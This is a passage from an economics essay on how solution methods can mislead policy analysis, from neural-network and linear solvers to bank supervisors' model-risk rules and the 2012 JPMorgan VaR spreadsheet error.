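With inflation at 1.1 percent, the rule calls for a lower rate only if output falls by more than 13 percent, or by more than about 3 percent if the paper's inflation figures are annual rates. Consumption falls by only 1.85 percent, although investment could fall by more. After the small tariff, inflation is −2 percent, so the central bank cuts the rate by almost 0.6 percentage points. The rule therefore appears to ease policy when the currency rises and tighten it when the currency falls, the opposite of what Ferrari Minesso and Frenzel describe in their brief. Policy could still be easier in real terms if people expect inflation to rise by more than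 the interest rate.

The later depreciation is also hard to explain by low interest rates at Home. In this model, investors must expect the same return in both currencies, so a currency they expect to fall has to pay more interest. If Home's currency is expected to fall from 2 to 12 percent below its starting value over two years, Home's quarterly interest rate would have to be about 1.2 percentage points above Foreign's. The paths of both interest rates would show which central bank is easing.

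One equation in the appendix also needs checking because its sign is probably a misprint. As printed, it makes Home's real exchange rate weaken when Home's consumption falls relative to Foreign's. Under the paper's definition of the real exchange rate, the standard condition has the opposite sign. The results fit the standard condition, since Home's consumption falls after the large tariff and its currency briefly strengthens in real terms. The code, which the authors offer on request, would confirm the misprint.

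### Consumption that doesn't return to its starting level

After either tariff, consumption settles about 0.13 percent above its starting level, even though the tariff has long since ended and nothing in the model makes its effects permanent.

Risk could be the reason, because cautious households save more. The economy would then drift towards slightly higher capital and consumption with or without a tariff, much as the small ToTEM drifted towards its resting point. A rough calculation suggests that the effect is of a plausible size. If consumption growth has a standard deviation of 0.8 percent a quarter, caution lowers the return on capital by about 0.02 percentage points a quarter. Capital then settles 0.8 percent higher and consumption about 0.14 percent higher.

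Solver error could equally be the reason, since 0.13 percent is smaller than the typical residual in the test model. The run without a tariff would show whether the drift is related to tariffs. To separate risk from error, the economist could compare the drift with that in a second-order perturbation solution, or retrain the network with all shocks set to zero. Without shocks there is no risk, so any remaining drift would be solver error.

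The paper describes the steady-state penalty in two ways. In the main text, the penalty applies only at the steady state, where it pulls the network towards the decisions households would make without risk. Under risk those decisions are slightly wrong, because cautious households would save a little more. The penalty therefore works weakly against the effect that the fourth phase is meant to capture.

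In the appendix's pseudo-code, the penalty applies at every sampled state. This would pull all decisions towards their steady-state values, even in a deep recession or under a high tariff. If the penalty and the equations pulled equally hard, households would react half as much as they should. Such a penalty would weaken responses but wouldn't obviously reverse them.

The results for the test model suggest that the program used the main text's version. If consumption typically deviates from its steady state by 2 percent, a penalty applied at every state would add about 0.0003 to the loss, or 25 times the losses in the table. If the losses included such a penalty, they would also rise with its weight, but they don't. This is less certain for the tariff model, because Ferrari Minesso and Frenzel write that a penalty is unnecessary after the early phases if the network returns deviations from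 the steady state. The code would also settle this.

### Retaliation in the data

To support the reversal, the paper cites evidence that the dollar fell after recent US tariff announcements. Ostry, Lloyd and Corsetti (*Trading Blows*, 2025) collected 35 US tariff announcements, threats and implementations from 2018 to 2020 and 13 from early 2025. They measured the size of each as the tariff rate times the share of imports affected, and recorded whether another country responded with a tariff or a threat within seven days.

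Between 2018 and 2020, the dollar rose when no country retaliated against US tariffs. For tariffs aimed at more than China, the peak rise was about 1.5 percent for each percentage point of effective tariff. When other countries retaliated against these broader tariffs, the dollar fell. The direction changed with retaliation even though none of the tariffs exceeded 2 percentage points.

The tariffs of 2 April 2025 were far larger, at about 14 points, and the dollar fell by over 6 percent against the euro. But every US tariff in the sample from then on met with retaliation, so these events can't separate the effect of size from that of retaliation. The dollar also fell less per point of tariff than in the earlier period. Ostry and colleagues see this as a possible sign of nonlinearity, but they also find that long-term US interest rates rose in 2025, unlike in the earlier period, which suggests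 investors had started to doubt the dollar's safety.

In the ECB model, Foreign never retaliates with a tariff, and nobody expects it to. Ostry and colleagues' explanation of the dollar's fall also relies on much of world trade being priced in dollars. A weaker dollar then hardly raises US import prices, so the Federal Reserve can support the economy with less inflation. This mechanism is missing from the ECB model too, because the exchange rate passes fully into import prices. The data therefore show that a depreciation after a tariff is realistic, but not whether a large tariff without retaliation causes one.

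Merendino and Monacelli (2026) offer another possible explanation for a depreciation, based on uncertainty about how long tariffs will last. In their account, people partly mistake a temporary tariff for a lasting one and borrow against the trade surpluses they expect, which weakens the currency.

The economist could add a Foreign tariff to the ECB model and simulate small and large Home tariffs, each with and without retaliation, solving all four cases with both the network and the perfect-foresight method. If a small tariff with retaliation already weakens Home's currency, the model can match the 2018–2020 evidence without the exchange rate changing direction as the tariff grows. If only a large tariff weakens it, the model conflicts with that evidence, even if its solution is accurate.

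## When linear approximations shaped policy analysis

Economists have not yet established which solver gives the right sign for the large tariff. In several smaller models, they know that a linear solution gave a wrong answer to a policy question, and they can identify the term or equation that caused the error.

### Insurance that seemed to do harm

In a standard model, two identical countries should both be better off on average if they can trade financial assets to insure each other against bad years. Yet several papers had found higher welfare in economies with incomplete insurance. *Spurious welfare reversals in international business cycle models* (Kim and Kim, 2003) showed that approximation error from conventional linearisation can produce this result on its own.

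Two farming villages are enough to show the mechanism, although Kim and Kim's own model is richer. Each year one village harvests 120 sacks and the other 80, and each is equally likely to be the lucky one. If they share, everyone eats 100 sacks every year. A log-linear solution, which draws its straight lines in logarithms, replaces the average of the two harvests with the average of their logarithms. Shared consumption then comes out as

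$$\sqrt{120 \times 80} \approx 97.98$$

The approximation understates consumption under sharing by about two sacks per village. Without sharing, there is nothing to approximate, because each village eats its own harvest. Suppose utility is the square root of consumption, which implies a mild dislike of risk. A village that eats 120 or 80 sacks with equal odds is then as well off as one that always eats 98.99. The program therefore ranks isolation, at 98.99, above sharing, at 97.98, when the correct figure for sharing is 100.

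The missing sacks are a second-order term. If $a$ and $b$ are the two harvests' deviations from 100 in logarithms, shared consumption is

$$\ln\frac{C}{100} = \frac{a+b}{2} + \frac{(a-b)^2}{8} + \dots$$

The linear solution stops after $(a+b)/2$. The next term equals 2.06 percent of consumption here, and adding it brings the answer to 100.01 sacks.

Dropping small terms is harmless if everything else in the calculation is larger. In a welfare comparison it usually isn't. Average utility is approximately

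$$E\,u(C) \approx u(\bar C) + u'(\bar C)\,E[C-\bar C] + \tfrac12\,u''(\bar C)\,E[(C-\bar C)^2]$$

where $\bar C$ is steady-state consumption. Risk affects both average consumption and its variance, and the two effects are of the same order. A linear decision rule sets the change in average consumption to zero but still counts the variance. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (2004), in *Solving dynamic general equilibrium models using a second-order approximation*, describe this as the source of Kim and Kim's result: the calculation includes some second-order terms and omits others. They point out that economists made the same mistake whenever they combined a second-order formula for welfare with first-order decision rules, which was common practice. Their remedy is to approximate the decision rules to second order as well. They prove that, at this order, risk changes only the constant in each rule.

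For a model with variable working hours, Kim and Kim (1999), in *Inaccuracy of Loglinear Approximation in Welfare Calculations*, found that the log-linear solution understated the gain from risk sharing by up to 20 percent of world consumption under certain parameter values. If the error is larger than the true gain, risk sharing appears worse than no sharing, and Kim and Kim argue that this reversal is plausible under reasonable parameter values. In the village example, the reversal occurs only when risk aversion is weaker than under log utility. With log utility, the linear solution finds no benefit from insurance, and with stronger risk aversion it ranks the two arrangements correctly but understates the benefit.

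Kim, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Calculating and Using Second Order Accurate Solutions*, consider first-order solutions probably accurate enough for fitting a model to data, but they are not accurate enough for comparing the welfare effects of policies that leave the steady state essentially unchanged. Two interest rate rules with the same inflation target are an example, so a central bank that ranks them by welfare needs the second-order terms. It also has to simulate the second-order solution carefully, because some obvious methods accumulate spurious higher-order terms and become less accurate over time. Kim and Kim (2007), in *Two Pitfalls of Linearization Methods*, describe another mistake, which affects the behaviour the model predicts. An economist who linearises the constraints before deriving the optimality conditions gets conditions that are wrong even to first order.

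### How much does government spending help at the lower bound?

The government spending multiplier is the change in GDP for each extra euro of government purchases. In normal times the central bank raises its interest rate when spending pushes up inflation, which discourages private demand. At the lower bound it leaves the rate at zero, so any rise in expected inflation makes borrowing cheaper in real terms and households spend more too. Influential papers from 2011 put the multiplier close to two or higher in this situation. Most of that literature kept the kink in the interest rate rule but linearised every other equation.

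Lindé and Trabandt (2017), in *Should We Use Linearized Models To Calculate Fiscal Multipliers?*, solved one New Keynesian model with and without linearising it. In normal times the multiplier is about one third either way. If the lower bound on interest rates binds for three years, it is about 2.1 in the linear solution and 0.65 in the nonlinear one. An extra €10 billion of government purchases would therefore raise GDP by €21 billion in the linear solution, with private spending rising by €11 billion, but by €6.5 billion in the nonlinear one, with private spending falling by €3.5 billion.

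In each version, Lindé and Trabandt applied a shock that reduced households' desire to consume, and chose its size so that both versions stayed at the bound for the same number of quarters. They then added a small increase in government spending. Keeping the economy at the bound for eight quarters takes a shock of 0.41 in the nonlinear version and only 0.17 in the linear one. If they had used the same shock in both, the nonlinear economy would have left the bound sooner, and the gap between the multipliers would probably have been wider.

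The difference comes almost entirely from how firms set prices. In this model, a firm that raises its price above its competitors' loses many customers, while one that cuts its price gains few. Firms in a deep slump therefore have little reason to cut prices, or to raise them again when the government spends more. Expected inflation hardly moves, so neither does the real interest rate. Linearisation replaces this bent demand curve with a straight line, which makes inflation respond far too strongly. Lindé and Trabandt confirmed this by linearising only the pricing equations and the resource constraint, which says that total uses of output equal production. The simulated slump was very close to the one in the fully linear model.

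In the linear solution, a stimulus can pay for itself if the economy stays at the lower bound long enough, and spending cuts can fail to reduce public debt. Neither happens in the nonlinear solution. Lindé and Trabandt note, however, that their model has an unusually low multiplier in normal times, and that a temporary stimulus might still pay for itself in a model with a higher one.

Lindé and Trabandt also offer an explanation for the "missing deflation" after 2008. Linear models implied a long period of falling prices, and when it never came, economists looked for economic reasons. In the nonlinear solution, inflation turns negative only briefly. If they are right, the puzzle resulted from a solver error.

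### A tax cut with the opposite effect on employment

Braun, Boneva and Waki also found small multipliers in *Some unpleasant properties of loglinearized solutions when the nominal rate is zero* (Bank of England working paper, 2015; journal version, 2016), but mostly for a different reason. They chose their model's shocks to reproduce the US recession after 2008, when output fell by 7 percent and inflation by only 1 percentage point. When inflation moves so little, government spending can do little to lower the real interest rate. With their preferred parameters, the multiplier is below 1.05 if people expect the interest rate to stay at the bound for less than about 3.7 quarters, and below 1 if they expect more than about seven. In between it is larger, but it exceeds 1.5 only in a very narrow range just short of seven quarters. The linear solution gives roughly the same multipliers, so the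 choice of solver doesn't explain the disagreement with earlier work.

The solver does matter for whether cutting taxes on labour raises employment. Linear solutions had produced a "paradox of toil", in which a tax cut lowers firms' costs and prices fall. The real interest rate then rises because the central bank can't respond, and employment drops. In the nonlinear solution, employment can rise instead.

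The reversal comes from the cost of changing prices, which uses up a share of output equal to

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\pi^2$$

where $\pi$ is quarterly inflation and $\gamma$ is about 458. At zero inflation both the cost and its slope are zero, so linearising there deletes it. When prices fall by 0.25 percent a quarter, the cost is still only 0.14 percent of output. But at 0.35 percent it has already doubled to 0.28 percent, and firms need workers for that repricing too.

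In one case, the economy has a 40 percent chance of staying at the bound each quarter. If quarterly inflation rises by 0.1 points, cheaper real borrowing raises employment by about 0.07 percent. Less deflation also means less repricing, which lowers employment by about 0.14 percent. The linear solution includes only the gain, so it has the wrong sign for the link between inflation and labour demand.

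At the bound, the model's Euler equation ties consumption to expected inflation, which the tax cut lowers. Consumption therefore falls in the nonlinear solution too, even when employment rises, and most of the additional hours go into changing prices. The linear solution is wrong about employment, but correcting that error would not make the tax cut useful to a government that wanted households to consume more.

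Braun and colleagues also found that the linear equations can miss an equilibrium, because they have a single solution at the bound while the nonlinear model sometimes has two. In one example, the first equilibrium has output 7 percent below normal and inflation at −1 percent, and the second has almost the same output and inflation. When the expected length of the slump increases slightly, prices in the second equilibrium fall by 16.8 percent a year.

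### The case for the linear results

Christiano, Eichenbaum and Johannsen (2016), in *Does the New Keynesian Model Have a Uniqueness Problem?*, defend the large multipliers. They find that linear approximations work quite well in empirically plausible cases. They argue that the bad results come from examples where output is more than about 20 percent from its steady state, and that nobody should expect a linear approximation to work there.

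They accept that the nonlinear model has several equilibria but consider only one of them relevant, because people could learn their way to it. A simple version of their argument has flexible prices and people who expect next period's inflation to equal last period's. Suppose they expect inflation to be 1 point below target, and the central bank's rule implies that the gap between expected inflation and target must be 1.5 times the current gap. Current inflation must then be 1/1.5, or 0.67, points below target. People then expect a gap of 0.67 points, the next gap is 0.44 points, and inflation returns to target. The same happens if expectations start slightly above the deflationary steady state, so any small upward disturbance moves the economy away from that state. In the full model, the only equilibrium at the bound that passes this kind of test has a large multiplier, much like the linear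 one.

Christiano and colleagues do report one failure of the linear approximation. If the slump is long enough or prices are flexible enough, the linear multiplier goes to infinity. For the same parameters, the nonlinear model has no equilibrium at the bound, so the linear program returns a huge multiplier for an equilibrium that doesn't exist.

Braun and colleagues had already objected to an earlier version of the learning argument. In some of their cases two equilibria at the bound pass the test, and in others the equilibrium that passes lacks the recession the model is supposed to reproduce. The argument about distance doesn't apply to their tax result either, since output there is only 7 percent below normal. However, Christiano and colleagues show that nonlinear results in models with a direct cost of changing prices are very sensitive to how the economist specifies that cost, and the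 tax result depends on it.

Lindé and Trabandt report that the two solutions give nearly the same multipliers under the different pricing assumptions in Eggertsson and Singh, *Log-linear Approximation versus an Exact Solution at the ZLB*, where each firm hires from its own labour market and differences between firms' prices don't waste resources. A linear multiplier is therefore probably good enough for short spells at the bound. Whether it is good enough for a three-year spell depends on how firms set prices, and a government would need the nonlinear solution to find out.

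### The inflation surge of 2021 and 2022

By 2023 the complaint was about inflation rather than deflation. At the Jackson Hole meeting that August, the economist and former Bank of England policymaker Kristin Forbes said that the models' errors were larger than they used to be, according to Axios' *In Jackson Hole, central bankers see old economic models failing*. She advised watching incoming data and being ready to respond, which is sensible but doesn't explain where the errors come from.

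The ECB's staff had based their forecasts on paths for energy prices, interest rates and exchange rates that turned out to be wrong. To remove this source of error, they reran the projections with the actual paths. The models still underestimated the inflation surge, according to *Still fit for purpose?*, a post on the ECB's blog (Ciccarelli and Kornprobst, 2026).

One reason they give is that the models were linear. Firms pass on a larger share of an energy price rise when the rise is large or inflation is already high, but a linear model applies the same share every time. Another is that the parameters were out of date, because staff had estimated them largely on data from years of low inflation. Firms then passed on costs more aggressively than in the past, and wages caught up unusually quickly. Finally, the models lacked some channels. The ECB has since added a direct effect of oil prices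 to its New Area-Wide Model II, and it uses separate models for supply bottlenecks, which its large core models usually leave out.

A better solver could have reduced only the error from linearity, and only if that linearity came from the solver rather than the model. A solver introduces error when it replaces a curved relationship in the economist's model with a straight line. But if the economist wrote the relationship as a straight line, the forecast will still be too low even when the program solves the model perfectly. Ciccarelli and Kornprobst don't divide the forecast error among its causes, so the surge doesn't prove that a neural network would have done better.

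Staff could estimate each cause's share of the error with further reruns. They would first solve the old equations nonlinearly with the old parameters, then re-estimate the parameters, and then add the missing channels, recording how much of the error disappears after each step. The order matters because the causes interact. Re-estimating a linear model on data that include the surge raises its pass-through in every period, so it may then overpredict inflation after a small shock in a calm year.

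### From pass-through to the interest rate

The ECB has estimated how much a linear model can understate the effect of energy and food prices on core prices, which exclude both. If energy and food prices rise permanently by 10 percent, core prices rise by 0.09 percent in the linear model and by 0.12 to 0.22 percent in the nonlinear model, depending on how high inflation already is and how tight the labour market is.

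As an illustration, assume that the whole difference appears in a single year's inflation and that the central bank follows a rule with the standard coefficient of 1.5. The largest possible effect on the interest rate is then

$$1.5 \times (0.22 - 0.09) \approx 0.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

This is slightly less than an ordinary quarter-point move. At the lower end of the range, it is under 0.05 points. Both figures are probably too high, because the estimates describe the price level, which could take longer than a year to rise by that much, and because core prices are only part of the consumer price index. Also, no central bank sets its rate mechanically by such a rule.

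A larger rise in energy and food prices, of 40 percent, would quadruple the gap to about 0.5 points and the effect on the interest rate to about 0.8 points, even if firms passed on the same share of the increase. The ECB has found that this share rises with the size of the shock, so the true gap would be wider.

For its March 2026 scenarios, which included an escalation of the war in the Middle East, the ECB adjusted the core model's responses to match the severity of each scenario instead of scaling up the baseline. Such adjustments correct a known weakness quickly, and anyone can see which coefficient the staff changed. But they are only as reliable as the separate evidence behind them, and they cover only the relationships that the staff thought to adjust.

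### Errors that theory predicts and errors that need a search

Economists can often work out where a linear solution will fail before they run it. It leaves out curvature, the effect of risk on decisions, and any kink they haven't imposed separately. For smooth models, they also know roughly how the error grows. Halving the difference between the villages' harvests, from 120 and 80 to 110 and 90, cuts the error to a quarter, so each village loses half a sack instead of two. The second-order term also gives the direction of the error.

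A reviewer who knows the model's equations can predict that a linear solution will be inaccurate when interest rates stay at their lower bound for a long time. A neural network's error has no comparable formula, so the reviewer has to search for the conditions under which the network is inaccurate.

Yet predictable errors went uncorrected for years. The standard linearisation that Kim and Kim criticised dates from a 1988 paper, and researchers published spurious welfare rankings before anyone explained them. Theory had always implied that linear approximations become inaccurate far from the steady state, but only a nonlinear solution could show that a multiplier of 2.1 should be 0.65. Comparing linear solutions doesn't expose such errors either, because two teams that linearise the same model correctly get the same wrong answer. Two networks with different starting weights, however, may disagree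 and reveal that something is wrong.

The best argument for using networks despite their opacity is that a bank that keeps its old method also keeps that method's error. Suppose a network overstated Lindé and Trabandt's nonlinear multiplier of 0.65 by half, a terrible result by the standards of the field. Its answer of 0.98 would still be much closer than the linear solution's 2.1. Near the steady state, however, the linear solution is more accurate, with an error of practically zero.

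These episodes don't show that a bank needs a neural network. Braun and colleagues reduced their model to two equations in two unknowns. Lindé and Trabandt used Dynare's perfect-foresight method, which took a fraction of a second, and then checked the result with a global method that took several hours. Allowing for risk hardly changed the nonlinear multiplier, though it raised the linear one further. When risk matters little, perfect foresight removes most of the linearisation error, and its solution is easier to inspect than a network's weights.

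Neural networks become attractive when risk matters and the model has many state variables. In 2017 Lindé and Trabandt noted that economists had typically not applied methods that account for risk to models with more than four or five state variables. Ciccarelli and Kornprobst credit deep learning and a faster method, linear in its basic form, with making full HANK models practical at the scale policy work requires. For such a model with interest rates near their lower bound, a central bank can use the linear solution, an accurate solution of a much simpler model, or a network. A bank that rejects the network because nobody can put a firm limit on the network's error should still estimate the error of the alternative it chooses.

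## Model-risk rules that supervisors set for commercial banks

Commercial banks use models to price loans, value securities and calculate how much capital they need, and a mistake in a model can cost billions. Bank supervisors have therefore written detailed rules on how to look for such mistakes. They wrote the rules mainly for statistical models of borrowers and markets, but the definitions of a model are broad enough to include an economic model solved with a neural network.

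### The US guidance of 2011

The best-known text is the *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7), which the Federal Reserve issued in 2011 jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. It defines a model as any quantitative approach that uses theories and assumptions from statistics, economics, finance or mathematics to turn input data into numerical estimates. Banks had to validate every component of a model, including the processing between input and output. The solver of an economic model is part of that processing.

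The Federal Reserve named two main sources of model risk. A model may contain fundamental errors and produce inaccurate output, or people may use a sound model wrongly or misunderstand its limits. Solver error belongs to the first kind. Running a scenario far outside the states on which a network was trained is an example of the second, even if the network is accurate elsewhere.

Validation had three core elements:

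- **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers assess the design, the evidence for the chosen methods and the judgement that went into them.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank checks that the model still works as intended when markets, products or uses change. This can include benchmarking, which means comparing the model with alternatives.
- **Outcomes analysis.** The bank compares the model's output with what actually happened. Back-testing does this for a period that the developers did not use to build the model.

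The people who validate a model should generally not have built it, should not use it and should have no stake in the result of the validation. They also need enough power to act on what they find. The guidance uses the term "effective challenge" for this kind of review, which depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers cannot provide it if the trading desk can ignore them or if they cannot follow the mathematics.

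The Federal Reserve also anticipated that some tests would be impossible, for example because data are lacking. In that case senior managers should know about the gap in testing when they use the model, and they can adjust its output, restrict its use or rely on other models as well.

### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the US agencies replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued the same day, withdrew the OCC's version of the 2011 guidance and its examiners' handbook on model risk.

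The new guidance keeps effective challenge, independent review, monitoring and the comparison of model results with actual outcomes, but it is much looser. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to organisations with more than $30 billion in assets. It lets banks decide when to review each model, while the old text called for a review at least once a year. Supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

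The definition of a model is also narrower. It now covers only "complex" methods, excludes simple arithmetic such as that in spreadsheets, and no longer mentions mathematical theories. A bank could have treated a solver as a separate model under the 2011 wording, but the solver now more plausibly counts as part of an economic model. A bank that switches from perturbation to a neural network could therefore record this as a technical change to an existing model. It should still review the change, because the two solvers can give different answers to the same question.

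The Federal Reserve's model-risk guidance excludes generative AI, which produces things like text and images, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are new and changing quickly. Its principles apply to other AI models, so they cover a neural network that calculates working hours from wealth and productivity.

The OCC confirmed this division in November 2026, when it gave its examiners a separate framework for banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the US government's new name for AI. A footnote in the framework (OCC, 2026) keeps non-generative, non-agentic systems under the April principles. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. The agencies also said in April that they would request information on how banks use AI, so the US position may change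 again.

### Britain and Canada

Britain has stricter rules, which the Bank of England's supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority, set out in *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023). Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has published a new version of its rules, *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect in 2027.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Canada |
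|---|---|---|---|
| Text | SR 26-2 | SS1/23 | Guideline E-23 |
| In force | since 17 April 2026 | since 17 May 2024 | from 1 May 2027 |
| Aimed at | mainly banking organisations with over $30 billion in assets | banks, building societies and designated investment firms allowed to calculate capital with their own models | all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers |
| Machine learning | covered, except generative and agentic AI | covered like any other technique | named in the definition of a model |
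| Accountability | each organisation decides | a named senior manager, with a self-assessment at least yearly | senior management, with controls in proportion to risk |

Canada's 2017 guideline for deposit-taking institutions applies until May 2027. Some firms asked the supervisor, OSFI, to narrow the definition of a model in the new guideline, but OSFI deliberately kept it broad and expects firms to match their controls to each model's risk.

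British supervisors have gone furthest in explaining what machine learning changes. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), the slides from an October 2025 meeting with 21 firms, describes several weaknesses. Some firms had a policy of rating every machine-learning model at least medium in complexity, but their lists rated such models low. Testing on data held back from training can miss a problem if all the data come from the same unrepresentative sample. Popular tools that estimate how much each input contributed to a network's output can rank the inputs wrongly when the inputs are correlated. The supervisors also suggested that a simpler technique is sometimes better if machine learning improves performance only a little.

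Two deputy governors of the Bank of England told ministers in April 2026 that the British principles aren't tied to a particular technology and that the Bank intended to build on them that year (Breeden and Woods, 2026).

### How a halved volatility passed review at JPMorgan

In 2012 JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies default. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, made the trades. Reports by JPMorgan's own Management Task Force (January 2013) and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (March 2013) describe what went wrong with the office's risk model.

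The model calculated value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in twenty. One of its inputs was how much default rates implied by market prices had moved from one day to the next. The developer intended to measure each move relative to the average of the old and new rates:

$$\text{intended change} = \frac{\text{new}-\text{old}}{(\text{new}+\text{old})/2} \qquad\qquad \text{spreadsheet} = \frac{\text{new}-\text{old}}{\text{new}+\text{old}}$$

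The spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, the intended formula gives a change of 9.5 percent and the spreadsheet gives 4.8 percent. The spreadsheet's figure is always half the intended one, so the market looked half as volatile as it was. The mistake also affected the model's estimates of correlation.

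The bank's rules required its Model Review Group to approve the model before use, and the group did so in late January 2012. SR 11-7 was then nine months old. The Task Force's account shows how little the approval established:

- The developer had never built a VaR model before, and had asked for more support than the bank provided.
- The office that wanted the model was also the one whose risk it measured. It thought the old model overstated its risk, and in January its trades had pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit. It pressed for a quick decision, and the reviewers may have overlooked flaws as a result.
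- The reviewers required only limited back-testing and did not analyse the results sufficiently.
- They saw that staff ran the model by copying and pasting between spreadsheets, and called the process "error prone". They approved it on condition that the office automated the calculation, and then nobody checked whether it had.

The office's VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million under the new model. The spreadsheet error could account for a drop of that size, but the bank had expected the new method to give lower figures anyway, and the Task Force could not establish when the wrong formula entered the spreadsheet. The formula made the positions look safer while traders were adding to them, but it did not cause the trading losses. In May the bank went back to the old model and raised its reported average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

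The theory behind the formula was sound, but the program computed something else, so the episode is closer to solver error than to a bad economic assumption. A reviewer who worked out a single change by hand would have found the error in a minute, provided the formula was already in the spreadsheet at the time.

Outcomes analysis could also have found the error. If a model estimates volatility at half its true value and returns follow a bell curve, losses exceed a one-in-twenty VaR on about one day in five. Over 60 trading days that means about 12 breaches instead of 3, so a few months of daily results are enough to expose the error.

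SR 26-2's exclusion of simple arithmetic would not exempt JPMorgan's VaR calculation, because the calculation as a whole was a complex method. But a bank that decides file by file what counts as a model could now leave out a spreadsheet that feeds into a model. The Prudential Regulation Authority covers this case better, because it expects firms to verify that code and applications built by users are accurate, controlled and auditable.

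### What the rules would require for a network-solved HANK model

In *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, Lagan reports that an amendment of April 2026 brought stress-testing models under SS1/23 for banks that use internal models. If a large London bank of this kind used the HANK model of Kase, Melosi and Rottner in its stress test to project incomes and interest rates in a severe recession, the model would have to meet the British principles.

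OSFI's list of what a model inventory should record is a useful template. It includes a model's version, dependencies, approved uses, limitations and date of last review. The HANK model contains four networks, and retraining the steady-state network changes what the other three should learn. A single entry could hide this, so the central bank should list each network and its dependencies. Retraining also produces different weights from the same equations. Each set of weights is therefore a new version, which the bank has to store with the code, the random starting point and the stopping rule.

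The Prudential Regulation Authority also wants the inventory to state a model's operating boundaries, which it defines as the range of data used to estimate the parameters. For the HANK model this would be the US data from 1990 to 2019. But the networks learned their decision rules from simulated states, not from those data, so the range of states and parameters covered in training matters at least as much. A scenario can lie inside one range and outside the other. A bank that followed the definition literally would leave out the training range, which is the more informative of the two about solver error.

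**Conceptual soundness.** A validator would have to check whether an equilibrium exists for every parameter value in the training range, which of the two steady states training selected, and whether gradually introducing the lower bound explains that selection. These questions have little to do with data. The Federal Reserve allows banks to use interpretability measures or benchmarks instead of evaluating the theory where these are more practical. That is sensible for a credit-scoring network, which has no theory to evaluate, but the theory behind this solver is fully written down. The explanation tools also face the problem that the British supervisors described, because the network's inputs include the wealth of 100 households that all live through the same recessions.

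**Independent validation.** The validator should rerun the parts where an error could hide:

1. Write new code for the model's equations, and use it to compute the residuals.
2. Report these residuals separately for quarters at the lower bound and for every quarter of the stress scenario.
3. Retrain the networks from other random weights, and compare the scenario's results.
4. Solve a simpler version with another method, simulate data from it, and check whether the networks recover the parameters.

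The new code is essential. Suppose someone programming the grain household types 0.36 for $\alpha$ in the return on seed, where the model has one third. Training then leads to a planting share of $0.36 \times 0.96$, or 34.56 percent, instead of 32. Every residual is zero, because the program tests the solution against the same mistyped equation. With the correct equation the residual is

$$1-\frac{0.32}{0.3456} \approx 0.074$$

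or 7.4 percent. A reviewer who borrowed the developer's test code would approve the model, however many states the test covered.

The computing these checks require is manageable. Solving and estimating the HANK model took about three days on one graphics processor, so ten complete repetitions would take a month on one processor or three days on ten. Checking a new scenario takes much less time because the networks are already trained. Finding a validator is harder, because that person has to understand both HANK models and deep learning, must not have worked on the model, and needs the authority to stop its use. Pascal's discussion of the draft paper shows that competent, independent criticism can help, since some of the tests he asked for appeared a year later. But a discussant can't force anyone to make changes, so his criticism lacked the influence that supervisors require for effective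 challenge.

The Prudential Regulation Authority asks for comparisons with "challenger" models where practicable, and counts a different implementation of the same theory as one. A test for solver error needs such an implementation, but the full HANK model still has no independent solution. Kase and colleagues checked simpler versions against trusted methods, but those versions leave out inequality, most of the nonlinearity, or both, and the stress test depends on both features. Under SS1/23, the lack of a comparison should count against the model in its risk rating, which is a sensible approach.

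Supervisors expect the bank to set its own tolerance for errors, which it can derive from the decision the model informs. If each percentage point of lost output adds $200 million to loan losses, and the bank can accept an error of $20 million, output must be accurate to 0.1 percent along the scenario. The solver's published loss implies a typical residual of 0.1 to 0.3 percent, which isn't enough to establish that the model meets this threshold.

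OSFI lists events that should lead to a new review, including changes to algorithms or parameters, breaches of performance limits and significant changes in the data. Most machine-learning models become less accurate when the world changes, because they learned from older data. A network solver's decision rules, by contrast, remain as accurate, or as inaccurate, as when training ended, as long as the economic model's equations stay the same. New data may change the parameter estimates, but the HANK networks take parameters as inputs and need no retraining while the estimates remain in the training range.

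The bank should retrain the network if it changes an equation, if an estimate moves close to the edge of that range, if a scenario leads to states that training did not cover, or if the residuals along a scenario exceed the bank's threshold. The Prudential Regulation Authority warned firms that checks every six months may be too infrequent for models that recalibrate themselves. A solver with fixed weights could pass two checks a year and still fail on a scenario that the bank runs between them, so the bank should check the residuals every time it runs a new scenario rather than on a fixed schedule.

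### A scenario that never happens

The rules fit worst where they call for outcomes analysis, which means comparing a model's output with what actually happened. A stress test estimates what would happen to a bank if output fell by 6 percent while interest rates were at zero. The bank has nothing to compare with the estimate unless such a recession occurs, and even then the recession will differ from the scenario in its causes, its length and the government's response. Estimates of the effects of policy are even harder to check, because nobody can observe what inflation would have been if a central bank had raised its interest rate six months earlier.

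The bank could score the model's ordinary forecasts instead, but these reveal solver error very slowly. Suppose quarterly forecasts miss by 1 percentage point on average for reasons unrelated to the solver, and the solver adds a constant error of 0.1 points. To put that error two standard errors from zero, the bank needs

$$n=\left(\frac{2\times 1}{0.1}\right)^2=400 \text{ independent quarters}$$

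which is a century of data. The JPMorgan formula would have shown up within months because it halved the volatility and because a trading desk produces a result every day. Nor would twenty years of good forecasts in ordinary quarters say much about the network's decision rules in a deep recession at the lower bound.

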